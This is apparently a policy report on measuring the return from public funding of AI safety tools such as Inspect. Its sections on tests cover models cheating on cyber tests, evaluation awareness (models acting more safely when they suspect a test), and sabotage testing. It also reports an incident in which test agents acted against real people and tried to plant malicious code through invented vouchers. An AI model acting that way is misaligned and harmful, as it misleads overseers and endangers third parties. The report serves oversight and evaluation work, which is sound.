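For a safety tool, adding up the avoided costs of its adopters is more useful than any of these ratios. Suppose that a government pays for a new evaluation library, and 30 organisations adopt it instead of writing their own. Each saves 6 person-months, and a person-month costs £12,000. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

**30 × 6 × £12,000 = £2.16 million**

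If the grant was £500,000 and nobody would have written the library without it, the return is 4.3. Each adopter saves £72,000, so the project breaks even with 7 adopters.

The next step is to ask what the adopters would have done without the library. Suppose 20 of them would have used another free tool that suited them equally well. Those 20 save nothing, so only the other 10 count, and the total falls to 10 × £72,000 = £720,000.

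Maintenance adds to both the cost and the savings. One engineer at £12,000 a month costs the government £432,000 over three years. But the 10 organisations that would have written their own tools would also have had to maintain them. If that took each organisation one person-month a year, each saves another 3 person-months, or £36,000, over the same period.

| Assumptions | Value | Cost | Return | Adopters needed to break even |
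|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 would have built their own | £2,160,000 | £500,000 | 4.3 | 7 |
| 20 of the 30 would have used another free tool | £720,000 | £500,000 | 1.4 | 21 |
| The same, with three years of public maintenance | £720,000 | £932,000 | 0.8 | 39 |
| The same, with the maintenance that adopters avoid | £1,080,000 | £932,000 | 1.2 | 26 |
| The same, with a grant of £250,000 | £1,080,000 | £682,000 | 1.6 | 19 |
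| The same, with a grant of £1 million | £1,080,000 | £1,432,000 | 0.8 | 40 |

The last column comes from

**break-even adopters = total cost ÷ average saving per adopter**

In the fourth row, for example, 30 adopters save £1,080,000, an average of £36,000 each. At that rate, it takes just under 26 adopters to save £932,000. This assumes that a third of any additional adopters would also have built their own tools.

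The return ranges from 0.8 to 4.3 even though every row has 30 adopters, so counting users more accurately would not narrow that range. An evaluator would learn more by asking ten adopters what they would have used instead. A funder can ask potential users the same question before awarding the grant. If most of them name a free tool they like, the money is probably better spent elsewhere.

The cost of a person-month also needs care. Osborne and colleagues note that salaries differ greatly between regions and organisations, and that better-paid developers don't always do better work. If a month costs £20,000 at an AI company and £5,000 at a university, saving the company a month counts four times as much, although the university may do more useful safety research with the time. Reporting the saving in both person-months and pounds lets readers apply their own prices.

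### The evidence for months of saved work

There is very little public evidence of how much work an evaluation framework saves its users. The best available evidence is Apollo Research's remark, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, that some of Inspect's features would have taken Apollo months to build. An evaluator could cite this remark, but only as loose support for the 6 person-months in the example.

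The "months" in Apollo's remark could mean two months for one engineer or five months for a team of four. The simplest version of the calculation gives £720,000 with 2 person-months per adopter and £7.2 million with 20.

The remark was also about particular features, not a whole framework. An organisation starting from nothing might save more, and one that only needed to ask a model multiple-choice questions might save a week. Apollo didn't say that it would otherwise have built the features, and if it would have managed without them, the months of work overstate its saving.

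Finally, the remark concerns one organisation, which the institute picked as an example. Applying it to 30 adopters assumes that the other 29 saved as much. Interviews could replace this guess with a range. The most reliable answers would come from organisations that had written a framework before they switched, because they can check how long it took.

### When coding agents make rewriting cheap

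All these savings depend on how much work it takes to write software, and in 2026 AI coding agents greatly reduced that work for some large programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner, the creator of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, moved 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to another, Rust, in 11 days. Sumner supervised up to 64 copies of Anthropic's AI model Claude at once, some writing code and others checking it for mistakes. The model use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to do the job by hand.

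COCOMO II, with average settings, gives about 2,950 person-months for a program of that size, some 80 times Sumner's 36. Part of the difference is that COCOMO covers design as well as writing, whereas engineers who translate a program they know well can skip most of the design. The new version has about 780,000 lines. COCOMO would therefore value it roughly 50% higher than the old one, although Sumner tried to change as little as possible in what the program does. (Some of the extra lines may be comments, which the count for the old version leaves out.)

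Using the model saved proportionally less money than time. At an invented rate of $15,000 a month each, the three engineers would have cost $540,000, about three times the $165,000 bill for the model. That bill excludes Sumner's own time and the later work, including 11 rounds of security review and repairs to 19 faults the rewrite had introduced. Sumner works at Anthropic and used a version of the model that wasn't yet public, so other teams may not have been able to do the same at the time.

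GitHub's rewrite of the software that runs its Copilot coding agent was larger. Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, reports that it produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. It took about $120,000 in AI model fees and roughly three weeks of the lead engineer's time. The estimate for doing it without agents was one to two years for a whole team. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, points out that colleagues also reviewed the work and wrote the code that connects it to other programs, so the total effort was greater.

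The whole difference between the old and new costs is money saved only if the organisation would otherwise have paid the old cost. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, the lead engineer, Toub (2026), says that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. Sumner says that without agents the team would have kept the old code and gone on fixing its bugs. Neither organisation would have paid to do the work by hand, so neither avoided that cost. The same applies to a safety tool that an organisation would never have written for itself.

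Suppose that agents cut the work of writing an evaluation framework from 6 person-months to 1, including the bill for the models. In the simplest version of the example, the 30 adopters would save £360,000 instead of £2.16 million, and the return on a £500,000 grant would fall from 4.3 to 0.7. The return would fall because writing a framework themselves would cost the adopters less, even though they would still use the library to run the same tests and learn the same things about their models.

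A new grant would save less labour, but agents should also make the public library cheaper to write. If its cost also fell to a sixth, about £83,000, the return would be back at 4.3. An evaluator therefore has to use grant and rewrite costs from the same period. Comparing a 2024 grant with the cost of a rewrite in 2026 makes the grant look wasteful, even though organisations that adopted the library in 2024 would have had to write their own at 2024 costs.

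The two rewrites may also understate how hard it would be to do without a public tool. Engineer's Codex explains that rewriting suits agents because the existing program is the specification, while new software is harder because people often have to work out by trial and error what it should do. An organisation could probably have an agent copy Inspect fairly cheaply today because Inspect's code and documentation are public. If the British government had never released Inspect, there would be nothing to copy, so the cost of a copy underestimates what adopters would have spent without it.

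Agents reduce the cost of checking software less than the cost of writing it. Sumner could trust the new version of Bun largely because the project already had a test suite that makes about a million checks and worked equally well on the old and new code. A newly written evaluation framework has no such suite, and a mistake in its scoring may cause it to report that a dangerous model is safe rather than crash. Thirty organisations with their own private frameworks would each have to find such mistakes alone, whereas users of a shared library benefit whenever one of them reports a bug. Evaluators who ask adopters how much work they avoided should therefore ask about testing and writing separately, since testing may soon account for most of the saving.

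## From use of a tool to safer AI

Unlike a compression library, which does its job every time somebody runs it, a tool for testing AI models can run perfectly without making anyone safer, because it only produces information about a model. That information improves safety when it changes a decision about whether to release the model, restrict access to it or repair it. Only a few companies and government bodies make these decisions for the most advanced models, so use of the tool by one of them may matter more than thousands of downloads by people who can't act on the results.

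In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) derive this formally for a firm that pays people to check an AI system. If the firm's repairs don't depend on what the checks reveal, the checks are worth nothing and the firm loses what it paid for them. Their example is an AI system that conducts job interviews. Reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches between March and August 2026, but the firm changed the live system's behavior only three times in that period, so at most three changes could have been responses to the findings. The system did improve, but Zhang and Esposito don't attribute this to the checks, because they had no unchecked version to compare it with.

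An evaluator has to ask whether a tool's users have the staff and authority to act on what they find. A laboratory gains little from a better way to find a model's faults if it has no engineers free to fix them.

### The value of a test result

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* defines the value of information as the amount by which a signal could reduce expected loss if someone used it in the best possible way. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) applies this to AI advice, but it works equally well for a safety test:

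**value of a test = (chance that the result changes a bad decision × loss avoided) − expected cost of false alarms**

Suppose a laboratory runs an open-source safety test on a model it is about to release (all the numbers are invented). There is a 2% chance that the model has a dangerous flaw nobody has noticed. The test finds such a flaw half the time, and the laboratory acts on 80% of warnings. The chance that the test prevents a bad release is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.8%.

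The test also gives a warning for 5% of sound models. Acting on a false warning delays the release, which costs £5 million. The expected cost of false alarms is 0.98 × 0.05 × 0.8 × £5 million, or £196,000.

| Loss avoided if the test prevents a bad release | Expected gain | Cost of false alarms | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 million | £80,000 | £196,000 | −£116,000 |
| £100 million | £800,000 | £196,000 | £604,000 |
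| £1 billion | £8 million | £196,000 | £7.8 million |
| £100 billion | £800 million | £196,000 | about £800 million |

The test breaks even when the loss avoided is £24.5 million. If the loss is smaller, the laboratory would do better to ignore the warnings, since only 17% of them are correct, and the test would then be worth nothing.

If the tool cost £500,000 and the laboratory used it for one release, the return would be 1.2 in the second row and about 1,600 in the last, even though the test is equally accurate in both. People who disagree about how much damage an AI system could do will therefore disagree about the return on the same tool, and better data on downloads won't resolve that disagreement. An evaluator should show the result for several estimates of that damage and let readers choose the row they find most plausible.

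The table also attributes the test's entire benefit to the tool. If the laboratory would otherwise have used a test that finds 40% of flaws, with the same rate of false alarms, the public tool raises the share of flaws found by only 10 percentage points. With £100 million at stake, that increase is worth 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.8 × £100 million, or £160,000, instead of £604,000.

There is a good argument for counting even users who make no decisions themselves. A student may write a test that a regulator adopts two years later, and a company may take more care because it knows outsiders can check its model. Both effects are real but hard to observe, and neither grows in proportion to downloads.

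### Looking for documented changes

To trace the whole chain, an evaluator needs a record that includes the name of a publicly funded tool, the result of a test with it, and a decision that somebody changed because of that result. Company announcements, government assessments and outside testers' summaries from 2025 and 2026 often contain two of these, but none of those described below contains all three. Some system cards, the long technical reports that companies publish with new models, may do so.

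There is good evidence that government testing leads to repairs. In July 2025, experts at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that can operate a computer. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), they found two previously unknown flaws and combined them with an attack on the AI model, which let them take over the session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the safeguards against biological misuse. In response, OpenAI changed the product, how it enforces its rules and the programs that screen conversations.

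Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work, in which one jailbreak (an input that gets round a model's safeguards) led the company to restructure the safeguards instead of patching that single vulnerability. NIST, the US standards agency that hosts CAISI, says the companies made concrete improvements as a result of CAISI's evaluations. Everyone involved had a reason to present the work as a success, but the fixes are specific, and companies gain little by inventing vulnerabilities in their own products.

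Neither company names the software that the testers used. Inspect may deserve some credit, since CAISI and UK AISI both run evaluations on it, but OpenAI describes manual attacks, automated attack techniques and, in CAISI's case, help from ChatGPT Agent itself. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* also says the work benefited from in-depth access to the models and to details of their safeguards. UK AISI could probably determine Inspect's share of the credit in an afternoon by noting which of the reports came from tests run on it.

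Other records show that the tool was used but not that it changed a decision. CAISI used Inspect's built-in agent for part of its April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. CAISI found that the model was about eight months behind the leading American models, while DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months. A government department or a company might have chosen a different model after reading this, but CAISI doesn't report that anyone did.

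In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, would sabotage safety research. They built their test on Petri, an open-source framework for testing models' behaviour. They found no sabotage, and they don't say whether the result affected Opus 4.5's release.

Apollo Research builds all its new evaluations on Inspect, so its work is an obvious place to look. Its *Scheming research* has 13 entries on models from 2025 and 2026, each with a summary of what Apollo assessed and found. None of the summaries mentions a delayed or altered release. The most promising lead is from May 2025, when Apollo found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other advanced model Apollo had studied. An evaluator could ask Anthropic what it changed before the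 release, and ask Apollo whether it used Inspect for that test.

Companies based some of the biggest decisions on their own judgement. Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of a large increase in its capabilities, and instead offered it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. After an investigation that included expert-led tests, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cyberattacks, which requires extra safeguards. Public tools may have contributed to either decision, but neither company credited one in its explanation.

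A tool can also be used too late to affect a model's release. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the British institute didn't get Mythos 5.1 before its launch, so any tests it ran later could only lead to repairs. But a finding can stay useful for years. OpenAI checks that new models resist the jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing, so the report of a weakness in 2025 may still be protecting users of later models.

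### Whether disclosure laws will help

New American state laws should make some of these links easier to trace. Before California passed its law, MLex's *OpenAI and Anthropic vulnerabilities found by US, UK safety institutes* (2025) reported that the law would require developers to disclose their safety testing practices. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) is one of the documents companies have published to comply. Such a framework sets out how a company plans to handle serious risks, which helps in checking whether a test result should have triggered action, but it doesn't show whether the result did.

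New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. These incident reports will mostly cover failures, so they will contain little evidence of incidents that successful tests prevented.

Illinois may provide the most useful evidence because it will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). An auditor with access to internal records could trace a warning from the test to the meeting where managers discussed it. But the public will learn what the auditor found only if the auditor publishes it, and none of these accounts mentions a duty to name the testing software.

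Testers could help sooner by changing how they write their reports. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes that every evaluation report state which decisions its results inform and which outcomes would trigger action, such as stopping a release or redesigning the model. If the report also gave the tool's name and version, and the developer later recorded what action it took, an evaluator of the funding could trace the use of the tool to that action.

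### Tests that measure capability more than safety

Even when a company acts on a test's results, the test may not measure what its name suggests. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether scores on safety tests rise simply because models become more capable. If they do, a company can train a larger model and present the higher score as progress on safety.

They combined 26 chat models' scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model. They used the weighted sum that varied most across the models, which captured 70.8% of the variation in their test scores. Then they calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and the score on each safety test, as a percentage. A negative correlation means that more capable models tended to look less safe.

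| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotyped guesses when the text gives no answer | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventures | −49.9% |
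| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

The ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the first three safety tests tracked capability at least as closely as the capability tests tracked each other. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of a model's knowledge of ethics tend to follow capability, while tests of its behavior may not. They also warn that a low correlation doesn't show that a test is good.

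The models in that study are now old, but later work has found related problems. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 39 safety tests and 17 capability tests. Tests meant to measure the same aspect of safety often ranked the models quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ, often the only measure of bias reported for recent commercial models, correlated more with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests.

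*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) examined eight safety tests across 134 models and found that the tests measure three separate things, including how readily a model refuses requests. Models that refuse more do better on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and worse on OR-Bench-Hard, which checks whether models also refuse harmless ones. Averaging the two scores would hide how readily a model refuses.

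Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that the problem can affect a test run correctly on Inspect. They used the official Inspect version of AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an AI agent completes. The small Llama-3.1-8B scored as the safest of 18 models, but in another test, R-Judge, it recognised only 4% of harmless records as harmless. A weak model can score well on AgentHarm because it fails at the harmful task, whether or not it would refuse.

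R-Judge has a weakness too, because a program that answers "unsafe" to every question would score 0.69 on its main measure, higher than five of the 21 models that gave usable answers. Wang and colleagues conclude that a developer choosing between models can't substitute one test's score for another's. They don't conclude that the tests are invalid, since the tests measure different behaviour.

The safetywashing criticism doesn't apply to every test that tracks capability. A test of whether a model can break into computers should give higher scores to more capable models. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it was so capable, and a test that reliably detects such capability is valuable to a regulator. The correlation between scores and capability becomes a problem when a company presents a better score as evidence that its model has become safer.

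### Tests that models have outgrown

A test stops being useful for choosing between models once they all pass it. In CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the four models scored between 90% and 100% on three mathematics tests. On PortBench, a private programming test that CAISI wrote, they scored between 41% and 78%. Only the PortBench scores could have changed anyone's choice of model. Usage data wouldn't show which tests are still useful, because automated systems keep running old tests until someone switches them off.

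A ceiling means something different in tests of dangerous abilities. When a model first reaches it, its developer can no longer argue that the model is too weak to do damage. Apollo found that GPT-5.3-Codex scored nearly perfectly on its tests of the ability to sabotage AI research, and did better than people. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. Once a model has reached the ceiling, the same test can't show how much more dangerous the next model is.

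Models also cheat, passing tests without doing the work. In July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating in all of its tests of cyber capability. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system built with Inspect to detect it. Several AI reviewers read the record of each test and rate their confidence, from 1 to 10, that the model cheated. CAISI counts a case of cheating when the average rating is at least 5. These checks improve the tests, but results from before they were in use may have been wrong.

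Even a sound test's results become less reliable over time. For the interviewing system, Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks, unexplained drift makes an old score uncertain by as much as the largest change the firm's own updates had produced. They call the estimate imprecise, and other systems will drift at other rates. A change of reviewer can also easily be mistaken for a change in the product. In their data, two people who scored the same batches differed by more than the system's total improvement over five months.

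### Tests that models recognise

A model may behave better in a test because the situation looks like one. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and they usually measure it by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Souly and colleagues found such remarks in 17.1% of cases for an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 and 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 when the models reasoned before acting.

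The rates haven't fallen steadily since then. Forkast reports that Apollo found awareness of being tested in 43% of samples from a version of GPT-5.5 and 16% from GPT-5.6 Sol. But it gives a rate of 41.1% for GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a rate of about 9% for Claude Opus 4.7 in one of Anthropic's tests. These figures come from different tests, so they don't show which model is most aware. A model can also recognise a test without writing that it has done so.

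Models sometimes behave more safely when they recognise a test. In *SayDo* (2026), which tested models that control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it didn't. Part of that gap could be because the most obviously dangerous tasks also look the most like tests. In one case, a model reasoned that refusing might be the right answer in a simulated test, then poured the chemical anyway. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, likewise treats recognising a test and changing behaviour because of it as separate questions.

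In the worst case, a test produces almost no information. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. According to the passage of Anthropic's system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo found no extreme misbehaviour in early tests, but the model showed so much awareness of being tested that Apollo didn't expect to learn much without substantial further experiments. A count of users would include Apollo's work on that model, even though the tests gave Anthropic little reason to release the model or hold it back. Apollo's refusal was still useful, because a clean report would have been misleading.

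Testers are trying to make their tests harder for models to recognise. Souly and colleagues copied the tools and working patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. They took ordinary tasks from their own institute's use of Claude Code, ran them in the simulation, and asked models to tell the simulated records from the real ones. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But all the models found the sabotage tests easier to pick out than the simulated ordinary tasks, probably because few people ask an assistant to do such things in ordinary work.

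Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside testers need deeper access, including to a model's internal calculations. Testers could then look for awareness that the model doesn't express, or suppress it and see whether the behaviour changes. This would give interpretability tools a direct role in release decisions.

### False reassurance

A test can do harm by making a dangerous model look safe. An earlier xAI framework allowed deployment if a model was dishonest in less than half of the cases in MASK, an honesty test. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophe. If that is right, running MASK more often would make xAI's models no safer, and a pass could make the company less careful.

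The worked example shows how this can make a test's value negative. Suppose that without the test, the laboratory would have released the model slowly, which would have halved the £100 million loss from any flaw. The expected loss would be 0.02 × £50 million, or £1 million. With the test, the laboratory skips the slow release unless it acts on a warning. In that case 1.2% of releases are still dangerous, for an expected loss of £1.2 million, and false alarms bring the total to about £1.4 million. The laboratory is about £400,000 worse off, before counting whatever it saves by releasing faster.

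Careful reporting reduces this risk. Souly and colleagues say they might have missed a model that sabotages research only when it is confident it won't be caught, and they call their result "initial evidence". But a minister or a customer might read only that the institute found no sabotage. When evaluators interview people who used a test result, they should ask which precautions those people dropped because of it.

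### Harm from tests and attack tools

Running the tests can be dangerous too. In July 2026, UK AISI set AI agents a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, with internet access and some of the developers' safeguards switched off. Its *Incident Report* says that in 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and the institute has found no evidence of real-world harm.

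The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, so the agents didn't break out of their sandbox. It admits that it didn't revisit this choice quickly enough as models improved, and it is now restricting access and adding monitoring that can stop a running test. After incidents in other outside test environments, Anthropic used *Improving our alignment and security efforts* to ask every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of best practices.

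The institute can reasonably reply that it exposed the behaviour before it appeared in ordinary use, and that its security team stopped the tests within an hour of the alert. A small organisation running similar tests might not have a security team. Wider use of a tool for cyber tests therefore produces more findings but, unless the tool's default settings are safe, also creates more chances of an accident.

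Attackers can also use open-source red-teaming tools. Developers of these tools say that most of the techniques are already known and that defenders gain more from trying them first. OpenAI's account of its work with the British institute gives this some support. The testers knew details of the safeguards that attackers don't, and OpenAI had turned off the system that bans abusive accounts. By the end, the testers could find a general way around the safeguards only by using sophisticated techniques that set off many warnings, and those warnings would probably have got an ordinary user banned.

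That defence is much weaker for open-weight models. Within a day, a company can repair a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded, and nobody monitors how they use them. A new attack tool may help attackers for as long as the old copies remain in use, while defenders benefit mainly from the next version.

An evaluator should subtract the harm that the funding made possible. If attackers already have free tools that work as well, a new public one adds little harm, but for the same reason it probably adds little protection. Misuse rarely leaves a record of which software was used, so to estimate the harm, the evaluator will need to ask security specialists what the tool lets attackers do that they couldn't do before.

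## Planning the evaluation when the grant is made

Years after a grant, people struggle to remember what a tool cost, what they would have used without it and which decisions its results changed. A funder that plans the evaluation before paying the grant can have most of this recorded as it happens. The Next Generation Internet programme (NGI) is a good example of what happens without such planning.

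### What NGI didn't record

NGI provided about €140 million between 2019 and 2024, mostly through intermediaries that typically passed on 80% of it in smaller grants. The intermediaries didn't keep records systematically, which is one reason the programme has no central register of its more than 1,200 projects.

The programme had benchmarks and performance indicators for later work, drawn from a survey of 63 people in autumn 2018 that Stevens describes in *NGI Impact Measures and Benchmarks*. But an evaluator can't measure how much a project grew after its grant without knowing when the grant began and where to find the code. A public catalogue listed the projects by country and topic, yet Valayer still found "little evidence" of what individual projects had achieved. Valayer's survey didn't collect grant amounts, dates or repository addresses either. To get these details, Osborne and colleagues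 considered searching for the repositories by hand or surveying all the projects again, though some might not reply.

A later project, NGI Commons, took on the evaluation in January 2024. According to CORDIS's *NGI Commons*, an entry in the EU's database of research results, the team first planned a purely quantitative survey but switched to both interviews and repository data after experts tested the plan. By June 2025 it had finished interviews for five projects, including the social network Mastodon and the app store F-Droid, and was still collecting data on their activity before and after funding. Five projects are about 0.4% of the programme, and Mastodon and F-Droid are unusually well known. NGI Commons' *Public Deliverables* lists the final reports for December 2026, about seven years after the first grants.

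With dates and addresses on record, the evaluators could have drawn a random sample of projects and downloaded their histories in weeks. If recording each grant had taken an hour, the whole register would have taken one person about eight months, spread over five years. Better records wouldn't have solved every problem, because the projects differ too much for one survey to suit them all.

Starting the evaluation late also makes it easy to call any result a success. Valayer reports that 26% of projects had no further activity once the funding ended, and presents this as a "fail fast" approach. That may be reasonable for experimental work, but if the figure had been 5%, Valayer could have praised the projects for lasting. Valayer also found that every project that responded was aligned with European digital rights, so evaluators can't use alignment to tell good grants from bad ones.

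### From an aim to a measure

The Goal-Question-Metric method forces a funder to decide what success means before looking at data. Vic Basili and colleagues at the University of Maryland developed it because many software measurement programmes had failed for lack of clear objectives, according to *Measurement Frameworks and Standards*. It has three steps:

1. State the goal.
2. Turn the goal into questions that data can answer.
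3. Choose the measures that answer the questions, and decide how to collect them.

"Support AI safety" is too vague to be an evaluation goal. A university slide, *Goal/Question/Metric Paradigm*, lists four things to specify: the object of study, the focus, the point of view and the purpose. For a hypothetical evaluation library, the goal might be to examine the library (object) for how quickly its maintainers correct scoring errors (focus), as experienced by outside laboratories (point of view), to decide whether to renew the grant (purpose). The question is then how long a laboratory waits for a correction, and the measure is the median number of days between an error report and the release that fixes the error.

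The measure depends on when a correction counts as finished. Maintainers consider it finished when they merge it into the code, but a laboratory that installs published versions has to wait for the next release, which might be a month later.

Choosing the measures first and looking for a purpose afterwards is risky, because a code repository offers dozens of them. If a grant had no effect and an analyst tested 20 unrelated measures at the usual 5% threshold, the chance that at least one would look significant is

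**1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%**

CHAOSS also advises funders to start from their objectives instead of collecting every available metric. Its guide grew out of the toolkit by Osborne and colleagues and shares all four of the toolkit's authors, so the two recommendations aren't independent.

The Sovereign Tech Agency has applied the method retrospectively. Domenech Burin sorted the work promised in the signed contracts into goals and questions, then picked measures from CHAOSS's list. This was possible because the contracts described the work. But the study applied the same measures to every project, although the contracts covered different kinds of work. Domenech Burin warns against such mismatches, for example judging a maintainer's fellowship by the number of commits.

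### Three invented grants

Suppose that a government gives £500,000 over two years to each of three libraries:

- an evaluation library, so that small organisations can test AI agents for dangerous behaviour without writing their own framework;
- an interpretability library, so that university researchers can study the largest open-weight models;
- a red-teaming library, so that developers can find and repair weaknesses before attackers use them.

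The table lists one internal, one external and one safety measure for each library. All the numbers are invented. Months are counted from the start of the grant, and baselines cover the year before the grant unless otherwise noted.

| Library | Question | Measure | Baseline | Date | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation (internal) | Do maintainers correct scoring errors quickly? | Median days from report to fixed release | 40 | Month 12 | More than 20 |
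| Evaluation (external) | Do outsiders use it? | Outside organisations that ran a test in the past three months | 4 | Month 24 | Fewer than 12 |
| Evaluation (safety) | Do results change decisions? | Decisions on releases or safeguards that changed because of a result | 0 | Month 36 | None |
| Interpretability (internal) | Does it keep up with new models? | Median days from a major model's release to working support | 90 | Month 12 | More than 45 |
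| Interpretability (external) | Do researchers study larger models? | Outside papers in the past year that used it on models above 100 billion parameters | 1 | Month 24 | Fewer than 5 |
| Interpretability (safety) | Does it reveal faults that ordinary tests miss? | Share of planted faults that teams find in a blind trial | 40%, for teams without the library | Month 30 | 50% or less |
| Red-teaming (internal) | Do its attacks still work as intended? | Share that run correctly on current models | 55% | Month 12 | Below 80% |
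| Red-teaming (external) | Do developers use it in time? | Developers that ran it before a release in the past year | 2 | Month 24 | Fewer than 6 |
| Red-teaming (safety) | Do developers repair what it finds? | Weaknesses repaired in the past year that passed a retest six months later | 3 | Month 36 | Fewer than 10, or a serious attack traced to the library |

Without a baseline, nobody can tell whether 12 organisations is an improvement. A book chapter from the software consultancy Process Impact makes the same point about new development processes and recommends a small, balanced set of measures. Osborne and colleagues write that each project needs its own baseline, since some teams combine a week's work into one commit and others save every small change separately. For a new library, the baseline for use is always zero, so any use looks like progress. The number of organisations that already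 run such tests with other tools would be a more informative baseline.

All three safety measures are due after the grant ends. So the funder has to set aside money for the evaluation at the start, and the agreement has to require the recipient to answer questions in the third year.

The blind trial is the only row with a built-in comparison, and the other rows can't show that the grant caused an improvement. The organisers train hidden faults into some models, such as giving bad advice whenever a certain phrase appears, and draw lots to decide which teams may use the library. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so a good result would be encouraging but not conclusive.

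Changed decisions are rare enough that an evaluation may find none by chance. If the evaluation library would change two decisions in three years on average, the probability of none is about 14% (e⁻²). If the average is one, the probability is 37%. A funder that sees no changed decisions should find out why before it cancels the library.

### Records a funder can require

Every request for data takes time from people who have little to spare. *The Sovereign Tech Fellowship* (Sovereign Tech Agency, 2025) describes a 2024 survey of more than 500 maintainers, in which one in three were unpaid for the work and another 30% earned too little from it to live on. NGI's grantees asked for simpler monitoring. If reporting takes two days at an assumed €400 a day, it costs €800, which is 16% of a €5,000 grant but 0.16% of a €500,000 one. The funder should pay for this time and scale its reporting requirements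 to the size of the grant.

The funder should at least require a public cost record. One line per grant is enough, listing the amount, dates, aim, repository address and any other funding for the same work. When the recipient is an individual, the project's name can reveal who got the money. The funder can then publish a range, such as €20,000 to €50,000, and keep the exact figure for evaluators. The record contains no laboratory secrets and little that anyone could manipulate.

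The record doesn't need to account for every hour. One participant in the Sovereign Tech Fund's pilot round said that "Time sheets are definitely a pain" (*Evaluation Report Pilot Phase*, 2023). A team inside a larger institute, like the one behind Inspect, could instead estimate each quarter what share of its time went to the tool. The recipient's usual rate is also worth recording. None of the pilot projects could charge theirs, and some accepted 30% less. At that discount, a €200,000 contract buys work that would normally cost about €286,000, so a funder that used the contract price to budget for similar work at market rates would underestimate the cost.

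Funders should also put a consent question on the application form. Without consent, evaluators can't use rejected finalists as a comparison group, as Domenech Burin found. The form could ask for permission to keep the repository address and the judges' score, and to send one short survey a year later. Some applicants won't want anyone to know they were rejected, so the evaluator should publish only combined results. The judges shouldn't see applicants' answers to the consent question, or applicants may feel they have to agree.

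This would add about a minute to each application. NLnet, the foundation that handled about 800 of NGI's projects, already writes to every applicant with the outcome (NLnet, 2025). It could ask for consent in that letter, but the application form is better. Applicants who have just been rejected may be less willing to help than those who have just been funded, and that would make the two groups harder to compare.

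### Evidence that users have to volunteer

An open-source licence lets people use the software without reporting to anyone, so the funder can request evidence of use but can't require it. The funder could start a register of adopters, listing each organisation's name, a contact, the date of its last test and the tool it would have used otherwise. The OECD's empty page for Inspect suggests that public sign-up forms attract few entries, so someone will have to approach likely users.

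Some laboratories will agree to be listed only if their entry is confidential. An independent evaluator should hold those entries, especially when the funder also tests or regulates the laboratories. The public would see only a total, such as "14 organisations, 5 of them confidential", and the evaluator would contact a random sample to check that they exist. Developers could still pad the register with friends who tried the tool once. Counting only organisations that ran the tool in the past three months removes most of the incentive to do this.

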